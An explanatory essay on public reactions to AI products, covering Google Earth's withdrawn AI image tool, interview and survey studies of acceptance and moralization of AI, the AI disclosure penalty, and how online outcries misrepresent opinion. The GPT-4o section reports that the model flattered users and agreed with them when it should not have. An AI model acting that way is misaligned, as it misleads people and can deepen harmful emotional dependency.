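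Henk van Ess, a researcher who specialises in checking online information, also used Google Earth's AI feature to make images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. He told NPR that the tool had refused nothing. His post on X got more than 2.4 million views, according to The National's *Google Earth removes AI feature* (2026). Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* that NPR easily made pictures of a flooded US Capitol and of fires on Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal. Google removed the feature the day after launching it.

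People could already alter pictures with the same family of models in Gemini. Early in the war with Iran, fake images of damage to an American base in Bahrain had circulated, apparently made by combining Google Earth pictures with Google's AI. Google Earth's new button made such fakes quicker to produce. Journalists and human rights investigators use Google Earth for verification, and Van Ess complained that the fake was now "made inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true".

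Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public images, told NPR that satellite pictures had been "kind of a safe bet" because they were hard to fake. He worried that people would invent disasters and that governments would find it easier to dismiss real pictures as fakes. Governments could do this even if nobody published a convincing forgery made with the tool.

Google first replied that it blocked harmful topics and put an invisible watermark in every picture that its other tools could detect. The watermark helps an investigator who checks a picture, but not someone who scrolls past it on a phone. When Google withdrew the feature, it said that some screenshots "appear to violate our policies" and that it was working on stronger safeguards. Better filters would block fake pictures of bomb craters, but a fake picture of an ordinary road or a new warehouse breaks no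 obvious rule and could still mislead an investigator. Google came closer to addressing the objection in a longer version of its statement, reproduced by Fast Feed, where it acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world".

An opt-in setting would not have helped, because the people at risk were those who saw the pictures later. Moving the tool to a separate app or printing a large label across each picture would have protected them better. Google said professionals had found good uses for the feature, and an architect showing a client a planned building would lose little from either change.

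### The Princeton interviews

People objected to Recall, Attie and the Google Earth tool for different reasons, but a news headline can describe all three reactions as hostility to AI. Romina Mahinpei and her colleagues at Princeton University examined what lies behind such reactions in a September 2026 study, for which they interviewed 20 users of Bluesky and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. The interviews took place between June and August and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. Eight participants used only Bluesky, four used only Mastodon and eight used both. Twelve had some technical experience with the networks, such as developing software or running a server.

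Every participant considered the same seven uses of generative AI:

1. writing a post from the user's bullet points
2. making a picture to go with a post
3. shortening a post to fit the character limit
4. correcting its grammar and spelling
5. summarising the posts in a feed
6. choosing posts for a feed according to the user's stated preferences
7. helping users work out what those preferences are

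The interviewer asked what participants thought of each use, whether they would accept it from other people, and what might change their view. Two of the researchers coded five interviews independently and agreed on a set of codes, which Mahinpei then applied to the rest. The team sorted participants' reasons into three groups. Reasons about the technology include its energy use, its errors, who owns it and whose work it was trained on. Reasons about integration concern how the feature enters a shared space, including whether people can refuse it and tell when someone has used it. Reasons about use concern what the AI produces, whether anyone needs it and how much is left for the person to do.

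The second scenario shows why it helps to separate these reasons. In it, a Bluesky user writes a post about a local festival and has AI make a picture for it. One participant, P12, avoided making such pictures because visual artists would probably suffer most from them. P4 asked why the user couldn't find a freely usable picture online, but accepted that people would generate images anyway and wanted them to disclose it. A "made with AI" label would meet P4's main condition but would not address P12's concern. A model trained only on licensed pictures might partly satisfy P12, who also raised the use of artists' work in training, but P4 would still want the label.

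P9 had reasons of all three kinds. P9 thought that image generation used a lot of energy and often replaced pictures made by people, and that people needed to be able to recognise AI pictures. P9 might therefore accept a labelled picture that served a real purpose and came from an efficient model, but object if any of these conditions was not met. If a survey asked all three participants whether they approved of AI pictures, they could give similar answers that left a developer with no idea what to change.

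The same person could also judge two uses of one capability differently. P15 was happy for AI to shorten an announcement, but not a post in which someone had "poured out [their] heart". P16 liked the idea of users describing the feed they wanted, which is roughly what Attie offers, as long as users, rather than a company with a profit motive, held the controls. P12 first worried that summaries would come between writers and their readers, but softened after thinking of using one to catch up on a sudden trend. P1 started from "AI bad!" and reported a definite change of view by the end. Others, such as P19, kept much the same position.

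Mahinpei and colleagues apply their three groups to Attie. Some people may have disliked its reliance on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Others may have worried about what it did with data from across the network. A third group may have seen no need for it because Bluesky already had custom feeds. Running the model on users' own computers would address the first objection, and clearer rules on data would address the second, but only dropping the product or showing that it was useful would address the third. The researchers present these as possible reasons, and nobody knows how many of the 140,000 blocks each explains.

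The sample is too small and too unusual to show how common any of these views are. Most participants volunteered after seeing an announcement on the two networks. Many people join those networks because they want more control than larger platforms give them, so it isn't surprising that participants talked about control. They were also responding to imagined features, and the discussion may have suggested reasons they wouldn't otherwise have had. The scenarios varied mainly in what the AI was used for, and little in who supplied it or how it was introduced. The interviews therefore show that people care about how a feature is introduced, but they can't show how much that matters compared with what the feature does.

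### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without advance notice, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users found the new model colder and more curt. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a study of #Keep4o posts, found two kinds of loss. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work and now had to redo routines that depended on how it behaved. Others had come to regard it as a companion, and it did not matter to them that the replacement was more capable.

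Within about a day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it returned to their menu within a week. Free users did not get it back. He admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and said OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever retired GPT-4o.

OpenAI had reasons to want people to stop using GPT-4o. The model tended to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't, a fault known as sycophancy, and in April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made this much worse. Days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less than 6 per cent of the time in tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 per cent. In October it estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week showed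 signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

The conflict is hard to resolve because users may experience warmth and flattery as the same thing. Someone whose chatbot praises a business plan can't easily tell whether the plan is good or the model is agreeable. Daily use doesn't show whether the model is good for them either, since people return to harmful things like slot machines as well as to good friends. Altman raised this worry when he wrote about users who feel better after a conversation while the model nudges them, without their noticing, away from their longer-term well-being.

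Many of the protesters would reject that description. An adult who finds a chatbot's manner comforting, knows that it is software and has an otherwise ordinary life has a fair claim to decide what is good for them. OpenAI had also encouraged the attachment by selling a product with a warm voice and a memory of past conversations. If some users were dependent, removing the model overnight was a poor way to help them, because the most dependent would suffer most.

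A week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI tried to make it warmer without making it more flattering. It added small touches such as "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It later added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes probably satisfied people who had mainly disliked the new model's tone, but they could do less for people who felt they had lost a particular companion.

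On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. People protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

The 0.1 per cent figure is a revealed preference, but only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it in place of a newer default. The share among people who had a real choice was therefore presumably higher. The figure also counts someone who opened the model once out of curiosity the same as someone who talked to it for hours. Even an accurate count of the people who wanted GPT-4o would not measure how much they would miss it.

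### Where choice, privacy, notice and continuity conflict

People asked for a choice over both Recall and GPT-4o, but a default setting can help them much more when a company adds something than when it takes something away. If a new feature is off by default, people keep the product they had without doing anything. They lose a retired model unless the company keeps it running, which requires computing power and safety work and means continuing to offer a product whose faults the company knows. Releasing the model for people to run themselves would preserve it without OpenAI having to run it, but OpenAI could then no longer correct it or withdraw it from someone it was harming.

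Advance notice is easier to give, and Recall shows how useful it can be. Microsoft announced the feature four weeks before it was due to ship, which gave Beaumont time to test it and Microsoft time to postpone it, so the insecure version never reached ordinary customers. Google Earth's users got the announcement and the tool on the same day, and van Ess tested it in public on a live product. The drawback for a company is that competitors learn its plans and critics get time to organise. Notice also doesn't replace agreement. Users who learned in January that GPT-4o would be removed in February had time to save their conversations, but no say in the decision.

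Choice and privacy conflict when one person's choice exposes another, as when Recall keeps a friend's disappearing message. Signal chose to protect the sender, but a friend who writes by email has no such protection. Asking every correspondent for permission would make Recall unworkable. Excluding private messages by default would protect most of them, but it would also leave out some of the things people most often want to find.

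## Why people object: experiments and surveys

Someone who objected to Recall may have decided that a searchable record of their activity wasn't worth the risk of theft. They may have thought it wrong for software to keep such a record, however safe and useful it became. Or they may have disliked it because Microsoft presented it as AI, and would have accepted much the same feature as an ordinary search tool. Better security would win over a person who was weighing risks, but not one with a moral conviction. Psychologists have studied all three explanations, mostly in separate projects with different research questions.

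### Five qualities that predict what people accept

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans, a sample representative in sex, age and political affiliation, about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from ordering groceries to launching nuclear weapons. Each participant saw 12 of them and ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Participants then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). About 70 people judged each use. For each one, the researchers calculated the average acceptability rating and the percentage of participants who ticked each description.

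The researchers used leave-one-out prediction to test whether the percentages predict the rating. For each of the 100 uses, they estimated from the other 99 how much each quality raises or lowers acceptability, then predicted the rating from that use's five percentages. This meant that a use's own rating never influenced its prediction. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Predictions from risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent. Weighing harms against benefits therefore explains much of the variation, but people also care about dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability.

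How much each quality matters depends on the setting. Eriksson and colleagues calculated separate weights for personal uses, uses by organisations, and the treatment of AI itself, such as thanking or insulting an assistant. Each weight is the number of points the rating would change on the seven-point scale if everybody rather than nobody ticked that quality.

| | Personal uses | Uses by organisations | Treatment of AI |
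|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.90 | 5.92 | 6.44 |
| Benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 | +0.26 |
| Risk | −1.04 | −1.64 | −2.01 |
| Dishonesty | −1.16 | −2.27 | −2.73 |
| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Reduced accountability | −0.11 | −0.99 | −0.81 |

Benefit was statistically significant only for personal uses, and reduced accountability only for uses by organisations.

Letting AI manage and automatically order household groceries was one of the most acceptable uses. Of the people who judged it, 80 per cent saw a benefit, 16 per cent saw a risk, 6 per cent thought it unnatural and 20 per cent thought it reduced accountability. Nobody thought it dishonest. The predicted rating is 3.90 + (2.72 × 0.80) − (1.04 × 0.16) − (1.59 × 0.06) − (0.11 × 0.20), or about 5.79. The actual rating was 5.74.

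A romantic relationship with an AI robot got 1.89, one of the lowest ratings. Only 11 per cent saw a benefit and 97 per cent called it unnatural, while 42 per cent thought it risky, 26 per cent dishonest and 12 per cent a threat to accountability. The same weighted sum gives 1.91. The researchers fitted these weights to all 40 personal uses, including these two, so the close match is weaker evidence than the leave-one-out result. Perceived risk alone would not have produced this ranking, because 94 per cent of people thought an empty self-driving car was risky, yet it got 3.43.

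"Unnatural" can't be just another word for "I don't like it". Of those asked about relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis, 58 per cent thought it unnatural, but the group still rated it slightly acceptable overall, at 4.25, presumably because 62 per cent also saw a benefit.

A more serious worry is that the same people supplied both the ticks and the ratings. Someone who disliked robot nurses could tick "risky" and "dishonest" to match their rating. Eriksson and colleagues therefore compared the people who found each use acceptable with those who found it unacceptable. The two groups largely agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and agreed fairly well about dishonesty and unnaturalness, but they hardly agreed on which uses were beneficial (0.20). When the researchers gave both groups' perceptions equal weight, the five qualities explained 46.6 per cent of the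 variation. This test is probably too strict, because people who see a real benefit have good reason to find a use acceptable, and equal weighting removes part of that effect as if it were bias. But the result suggests that 91.4 per cent overstates how far the qualities cause the judgments.

The low agreement about benefit matters for companies because benefit had the largest weight in people's judgments of personal uses. A company that answers critics by listing what its product can do is appealing to benefit, the quality that supporters and opponents see most differently.

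The survey also can't explain some of the largest backlashes. Consent isn't one of the five qualities, and the 100 uses don't include making pictures of strangers or training on artists' work. The only item that mentions consent is about reading an AI assistant's learning algorithms without the assistant's consent. Some participants may have counted a lack of consent as dishonesty or risk, but the study can't show how much weight they would have given consent itself.

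Other items are closer to the earlier cases. Letting AI track all one's actions in return for more personal help, which resembles Recall, scored exactly 4, the neutral point. Using AI to improve the style of all one's personal messages scored 5.21, well above neutral, although viewers had attacked Google for suggesting AI help with a child's fan letter. The item doesn't mention a child or a hero. People can approve of a use in general and still reject an example that removes what they value about the occasion, which is one reason a company can't rely on a table like this one alone to predict how people will react to its next product.

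### Opposition as a moral conviction

Psychologists call an attitude a moral conviction when the person holding it experiences it as a matter of objective right and wrong, not just a preference. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which summarises this research, links such convictions to political engagement and resistance to majority opinion. Preferences can turn into convictions, a process called moralization. Someone might give up meat for their health and later come to believe nobody should eat it.

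Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI has become a moral issue. They first analysed moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found that AI was moralized about as much as vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Moralization rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines are weak evidence of public opinion, since journalists write them to attract readers, but they show that people were seeing AI presented as a moral issue.

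The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they would still oppose the use even if it proved safe and beneficial. Most also showed quantity insensitivity, the view that a little of something is as wrong as a lot, and universalism, the view that the use would be wrong even where everybody accepted it. An earlier version of the paper reported that most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI, three of the four uses studied, disregarded risks and benefits.

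"Most opponents" can be a small share of the public. If 6 per cent of people oppose a use, those who would oppose it whatever the consequences make up between 3 and 6 per cent of the public. If 44 per cent oppose it, they make up at least 22 per cent.

A single underlying attitude explained the survey answers better than separate attitudes to each use of AI. People who objected to AI art also tended to object to AI lawyers and AI companions, which have little in common except AI. When asked why they objected, people who moralized AI mostly gave practical reasons. The earlier version took the single attitude as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and shape later rationalizations about harm.

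That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Finding a single underlying attitude shows that a person's answers go together, which might be because the person distrusts technology companies or has seen chatbots make mistakes. The practical reasons people give may also be their real ones. An illustrator who says that AI art will take work from illustrators isn't obviously covering up a gut feeling.

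The researchers' last study gives better evidence that these attitudes affect behaviour. They invited participants from two of the surveys back, 75 and 573 days later, to do a task in which they could use AI. People who had moralized AI more were more reluctant to use it, even when it would have helped them. Each standard deviation of moralization, roughly the distance between an average person and someone who moralizes AI more than five people in six, was associated with a 42 per cent decrease in AI use. But people with a settled belief that AI is unreliable would also avoid it, so the task doesn't fully separate moral conviction from distrust.

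### Can opponents imagine AI that is safe and useful?

The evidence for conviction depends heavily on a hypothetical question. A person who says they would oppose legal AI "even if it were beneficial" may hold a principle that no benefit could override. Or they may be unable to believe in the benefit, and so answer based on the harm they expect. Psychologists have argued for a decade about how to interpret such answers on genetically modified (GM) food, and Yoel Inbar, one of the researchers behind the AI surveys, took part.

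Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64 per cent of a representative American sample opposed GM food, and that 71 per cent of these opponents were "absolutely" opposed. The absolute opponents had agreed that GM food should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", a statement quoted in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence* (2016).

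In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) called this "empty absolutism". They couldn't find a pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while acknowledging its benefits. Perceived risk was also the best predictor of absolute opponents' support for regulation, and it predicted their views even better than it predicted other participants' views. If absolute opponents really didn't care about harm, perceived risk should have had little to do with how strictly they wanted to regulate GM food. Disgust, which Scott and colleagues had emphasised, added almost nothing to the prediction. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) called these objections "Theoretically and Statistically Faulty" in the title of their reply.

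The link between risk and regulation doesn't show which comes first, because people who already think GM food is wrong may look for dangers and find them. Eriksson and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their ticks and ratings. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* offers more direct evidence from five studies of the survey question used to identify absolutists. Many supposed absolutists had misunderstood the question or couldn't give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified it and screened out people who couldn't answer validly, absolutism fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and constructive, most were willing to welcome it there.

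Inbar and his colleagues continue to defend the measure. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), a study of 1,599 people, found that 81.3 per cent of American opponents, 87.4 per cent of German opponents and 93.1 per cent of French opponents were insensitive to consequences. These people also cared more about the issue than other opponents and were more willing to campaign against GM food. The measure evidently picks out people with stronger views, but this doesn't show that those views are independent of beliefs about harm, because someone who was sure that a food caused cancer would also campaign against it.

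The GM research gives good reason to treat the AI figures as an upper limit on how many people object out of conviction, until somebody repeats the surveys with a clarified question. Disbelief in the question's premise may well be even more common with AI than with GM, because people have heard companies promise safety and then seen a product like Recall. A lawyer who has watched chatbots invent cases, for example, might reasonably refuse to suppose that a legal chatbot is nearly free of risk.

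Some people object to AI without doubting its benefits. An artist can accept that an image generator is useful, safe and popular, and still object that the company trained it on other people's drawings without asking. That artist can easily imagine the "even if it were beneficial" condition, so their answer would measure a principle. The opposition recorded in surveys of AI art may therefore be more principled than the GM studies would suggest. Researchers could test this by asking opponents about an image generator trained only on work by artists who had agreed and been paid. Opponents who accepted it would have a principle about consent, while those who still rejected it might object to AI art itself or to its effect on jobs.

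### When a flat refusal is reasonable

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues conclude that practical arguments alone may not overcome resistance to AI, and that gaining its benefits may require addressing people's moral concerns. That advice makes sense whether or not the concerns are justified. People who would keep objecting whatever the benefits are not necessarily being irrational.

Gray and Schein ask their readers whether child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, and nearly everyone would find it impossible to imagine the benefits. Gray and Schein use the example to show that a flat refusal can rest on harm, but it shows equally well that a flat refusal can be right. AI products have raised less extreme cases, such as sexualised pictures of real people made without their permission. Someone who says that nobody should make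 such pictures, however many people would enjoy them, is insensitive to consequences in the survey's sense. Few people would want to change that person's mind, since a right offers little protection if it gives way whenever enough other people would benefit.

Oldemburgo de Mello returned to the question in an August 2026 essay, agreeing that a principled moral stance on AI could be reasonable but asking whether it is, given what people know about AI and how moralization works. The answer surely depends on the scope of the principle. "Don't use my face without asking" identifies a wrong and the person who suffers it. The broader principle that "AI art is wrong" applies both to an unlicensed imitation of a living illustrator and to a picture that a disabled painter makes with a model trained on their own canvases. Someone could defend the broader principle, but they would need a reason other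 than lack of consent to object to the painter's picture.

### The same poem with a different author

The System1 panel that enjoyed Coca-Cola's 2024 film did not know it was made with AI. Disclosure experiments test the effect of knowing this by giving people the same work and changing only what they are told about its author. Researchers call the resulting fall in ratings the disclosure penalty.

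*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of these experiments, 16 in all, with a total of 27,491 participants. In the first, each participant read one of six poems that ChatGPT had written about impermanence, regret and memory. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that ChatGPT had written the poem and told the rest that a poet had. Participants then rated the poem's quality, its creativity and their enjoyment of it from 1 to 7. Since both groups read the same poems, any difference between their ratings had to come from what they believed about the author.

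Across the experiments, people gave lower ratings when they thought AI had written the text or helped with it. *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*, from Particle.news, puts the average fall at 6.2 per cent, or about 0.3 of a point for a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7. The penalty did not appear in every test. In the second experiment, for instance, which compared poems and prose, the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In another experiment, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people.

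Raj and colleagues tried to eliminate the penalty by telling participants what the AI could do, describing it in more human terms, and saying that a person had worked with it. None of these methods reliably reduced it. Berg called the penalty "sticky" in an account by Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, which also says the experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024. Readers have seen much more AI writing since then and may have grown used to it or more tired of it, but these results can't show which.

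A 6 per cent fall in the average rating could still produce an outcry if a minority of readers account for most of it. Every reader might take off 0.3 of a point, or nine in ten might not change their rating while the tenth drops from 5 to 2. The average falls by 0.3 either way, but readers in the first case would be indifferent to an AI advertisement, while the second group would include many people ready to complain. A company therefore needs to know how the ratings are spread as well as how far the average falls.

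The researchers' analysis suggests a more specific reason for the penalty than simple prejudice. Readers found the same text less authentic when they thought AI had written it, and this accounted statistically for much of the penalty. In two of the experiments, perceived effort mattered at least as much. Once the researchers allowed for how much effort readers thought had gone into a story, the AI label no longer lowered its ratings. This is what one would expect if Coca-Cola's critics meant what they said about human effort. It isn't proof, because the researchers did not vary authenticity or effort themselves, and a reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic.

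If readers value a poem partly as something that a person felt and worked on, it matters to them who wrote it, and they can't learn that from the words alone. A child's drawing on the fridge would also lose value if it turned out that the school had printed it. People can respond to the label "AI" because of what they learn from it, and in that case designers would be wrong to treat the reaction as a bias to remove.

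Disclosure also affects how people see the person who used the AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and whatever its wording. The loss of trust was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology, and greater when somebody else exposed the use of AI. After the Coca-Cola test, a System1 executive suggested that brands might avoid trouble by using AI quietly. That may avoid the penalty entirely, but it risks a larger one if a viewer notices signs of AI.

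People who work with AI also respond to disclosure. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes two experiments in which participants made pictures with an image generator under different disclosure conditions. It argues that creators who expect a label worry that audiences won't recognise their contribution, and so change how they work with the tool. Expecting a label could therefore change the picture itself.

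### Europe's labelling duty

Companies in the European Union now have less freedom to decide whether to disclose their use of AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations and professionals to disclose when they publish deepfakes, which the law defines as AI-generated or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

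The labeling duty doesn't cover all AI content. Most of the poems and stories that Raj and colleagues used would fall outside it, because fiction isn't meant to inform the public. A cartoon owl in a Christmas film probably would too, since nobody would mistake it for a recording. If an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work does contain deepfakes, the law allows a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment. Companies might try to make that notice as discreet as the small line of text Coca-Cola used in 2024.

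Even so, more people will learn that AI made a realistic picture they had taken for a photograph, and some of them will like it less as a result. The law would still be serving its purpose, which is to prevent deception. But complaints about AI content in Europe could rise without any change in people's values, because people would have more occasions to apply them. Complaints could also fall without a change in values if labels become so common that people stop noticing them.

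### Predictable averages and opponents who don't bargain

Eriksson and colleagues found that people's judgments vary with what the AI does, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found one general attitude behind opposition to very different uses. These findings are compatible because the first concerns differences between uses and the second concerns differences between people. In Eriksson's survey, only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings came from the uses. The rest came from differences between participants and from chance. The five qualities can therefore predict Americans' average opinion of AI grocery orders very well without predicting much about a particular American's opinion.

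Suppose that 80 people in 100 judge each use of AI on its merits and the other 20 give every use a 1. If the 80 give a grocery assistant 6 and an AI matchmaker 3, the averages are 5.0 and 2.6. Only the ratings from the 80 vary, so a formula based on the qualities of each use could predict the averages perfectly, even though a fifth of the people never respond to those qualities. If the matchmaking company then made its product more honest and the 80 raised their rating to 5, the average would rise from 2.6 to 4.2, but the other 20 would still give it a 1.

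Many people fall between those who weigh everything and those who reject everything. They will accept AI under some conditions, like most of the Bluesky and Mastodon users whom Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed. Someone may also have a firm conviction about one thing, such as the use of their face, and be willing to bargain about the rest. The disclosure penalty probably reflects all these attitudes, since people can rate a poem lower when told AI wrote it out of mild disappointment or principle.

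Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22), and suggested a cycle in which use leads to acceptance and acceptance to more use. But people who moralized AI went on to avoid it in the behavioural task, so at least some of the correlation could come from opponents staying away. If so, waiting for people to get used to a product would persuade the undecided but few committed opponents, because they would never try it. Learning about AI may not persuade opponents either. In experiments described in Scientific American, people who learned how image generators work found AI art less acceptable.

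Kodapanakkal et al. (2022) found that presenting technologies in moral terms made people less willing to compromise over them, and warned that this can entrench divisions. They also found tentative signs that people may stop seeing a technology in moral terms when they think of it as financially costly. Moral language may help campaigners gather support for a demand but make their supporters unwilling to accept half of it. Adobe could satisfy many of its customers by putting a promise into a contract, but someone who believes that all AI art is wrong would still object unless the company gave up Firefly.

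## How well an outcry represents the public

Some opponents of AI will bargain and others won't, but a company can't tell how many are in each group from the comments under its announcement. People who object tend to post more than people who don't mind, and platforms show some posts to far more readers than others. A simple model shows how misleading the comments can be as a result.

### What comment counts can't reveal

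Let p be the share of people who object to a product. Let r be how many times more visible the average objector is than the average approver, because objectors post more, because platforms amplify their posts, or both. The negative share of the visible comments, q, is then:

q = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

Suppose 100 people in 1,000 object to an advertisement and the other 900 approve, so p is 10 per cent. If each approver accounts for one visible comment and each objector for 30, readers see 900 positive comments and 3,000 negative ones, so q is about 77 per cent. If objectors were no more visible than approvers, r would be 1, and the same comments would mean that 77 per cent of people object. The table gives the share of objectors for other values of r, with q held at 77 per cent.

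| Visibility of an objector compared with an approver (r) | Share of people who object (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 10% |

Comment counts alone therefore can't determine p. A value of 30 is less far-fetched than it may seem, because the model counts everyone who doesn't object as an approver, including people who barely noticed the product. Someone who found a Christmas film pleasant also has little reason to write about it. Values below 1 are possible too, for example when fans crowd a product's forum or when the people who disliked it have already left.

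Changes in the comments are just as hard to interpret. With r at 30, a rise in p from 10 to 30 per cent would push the negative share from 77 to 93 per cent. But if nobody changed their mind and a celebrity's post doubled the objectors' visibility, the negative share would rise to 87 per cent. A company could measure r by asking a random sample of people what they think and how often they have posted about it, but the same survey would give an estimate of p without the comments.

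### How much louder objectors might be

The best evidence on r comes from research on politics and online abuse. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) drew on Reddit data in which 3.1 per cent of active accounts had posted severely toxic comments. Those accounts wrote 33.3 per cent of all content on the site, toxic or not. In the model, these figures give an r of about 16 from posting alone. People who object to an AI product are not the same people as abusive Reddit users, so 16 is not an estimate of r for a backlash, but it does show that r can be large before an algorithm promotes any posts.

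Lee and colleagues also asked Americans to guess how many accounts had posted such comments. Across three studies with 1,090 participants, the average guess was about 41 per cent. Participants were much better at guessing how much those accounts wrote. In the first study, their average guess was 38 per cent of all content, close to the true figure of a third, but they also guessed that 38 per cent of accounts were responsible. Together, those averages imply that r is 1. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes a similar imbalance in political posting, with a tiny, very active minority writing most of the content while most users only read.

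Platforms amplify any imbalance that already exists in who posts. Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest tweets first. Political tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed more hostility towards the other side, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect.

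Other users also encourage outrage. The psychologist William Brady and his colleagues examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Yale Alumni Magazine reported that people who got more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. If AI backlashes work the same way, r may rise during an outcry as the first objectors find that their complaints are popular.

Readers can also misjudge posts. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they were about something they had just posted, then had other people judge their outrage from the text. The readers perceived more outrage than the writers reported, especially if they spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the whole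 group's. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated observations in three of the five studies, but reproduced the results after correcting it. Some writers may have played down their own anger, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Still, a manager reading a hundred furious comments about a chatbot could easily overestimate both how many customers are angry and how angry they are.

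### The "vocal minority" argument

Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) argue in *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries, that opponents of AI are loud but few. They say social media rewards outrage, so a small group of artists, writers and heavy internet users dominates the discussion, while many professionals who use AI keep quiet because colleagues might shame them. They also point to the tools' popularity and to failed boycotts of films that used AI. Adobe's Firefly, for example, had produced more than 22 billion images and other items by April 2025. They conclude that opponents are "a statistical minority" with "virtually no leverage" over mass consumer behaviour. Woodbridge runs a studio that uses AI tools in production, so he has first-hand knowledge of the subject and a stake in it.

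The point about shame is a good one, because r depends on how rarely approvers comment as well as on how often objectors do. The top scores that unsuspecting viewers gave Coca-Cola's first AI Christmas film also fit the argument. But although a high r means that comments exaggerate opposition, most people may still object. If 60 per cent of people objected and were 30 times as likely to comment as approvers (r = 30), about 98 per cent of the visible comments would be negative.

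Some of the book's own figures, however, suggest that disapproval extends beyond a fringe. It reports surveys in which the share of game developers with a negative view of generative AI rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026. It also lists a YouGov poll in which 45 per cent of Australians said AI-generated advertisements made them trust a brand less.

Woodbridge and O'Hare are less wary of self-selected opinion when they discuss copyright. They strongly emphasise that 88 per cent of respondents to a British government consultation wanted AI companies to license creative work in all cases. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses, but the people and organisations who responded had chosen to take part, so the 88 per cent figure may have the same selection effect as a comment section.

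### What representative surveys find

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has regularly asked a representative sample of adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the overall results from Pew Research Center (2026) with the age breakdown from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

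| | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50–64 | More excited, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 9% |

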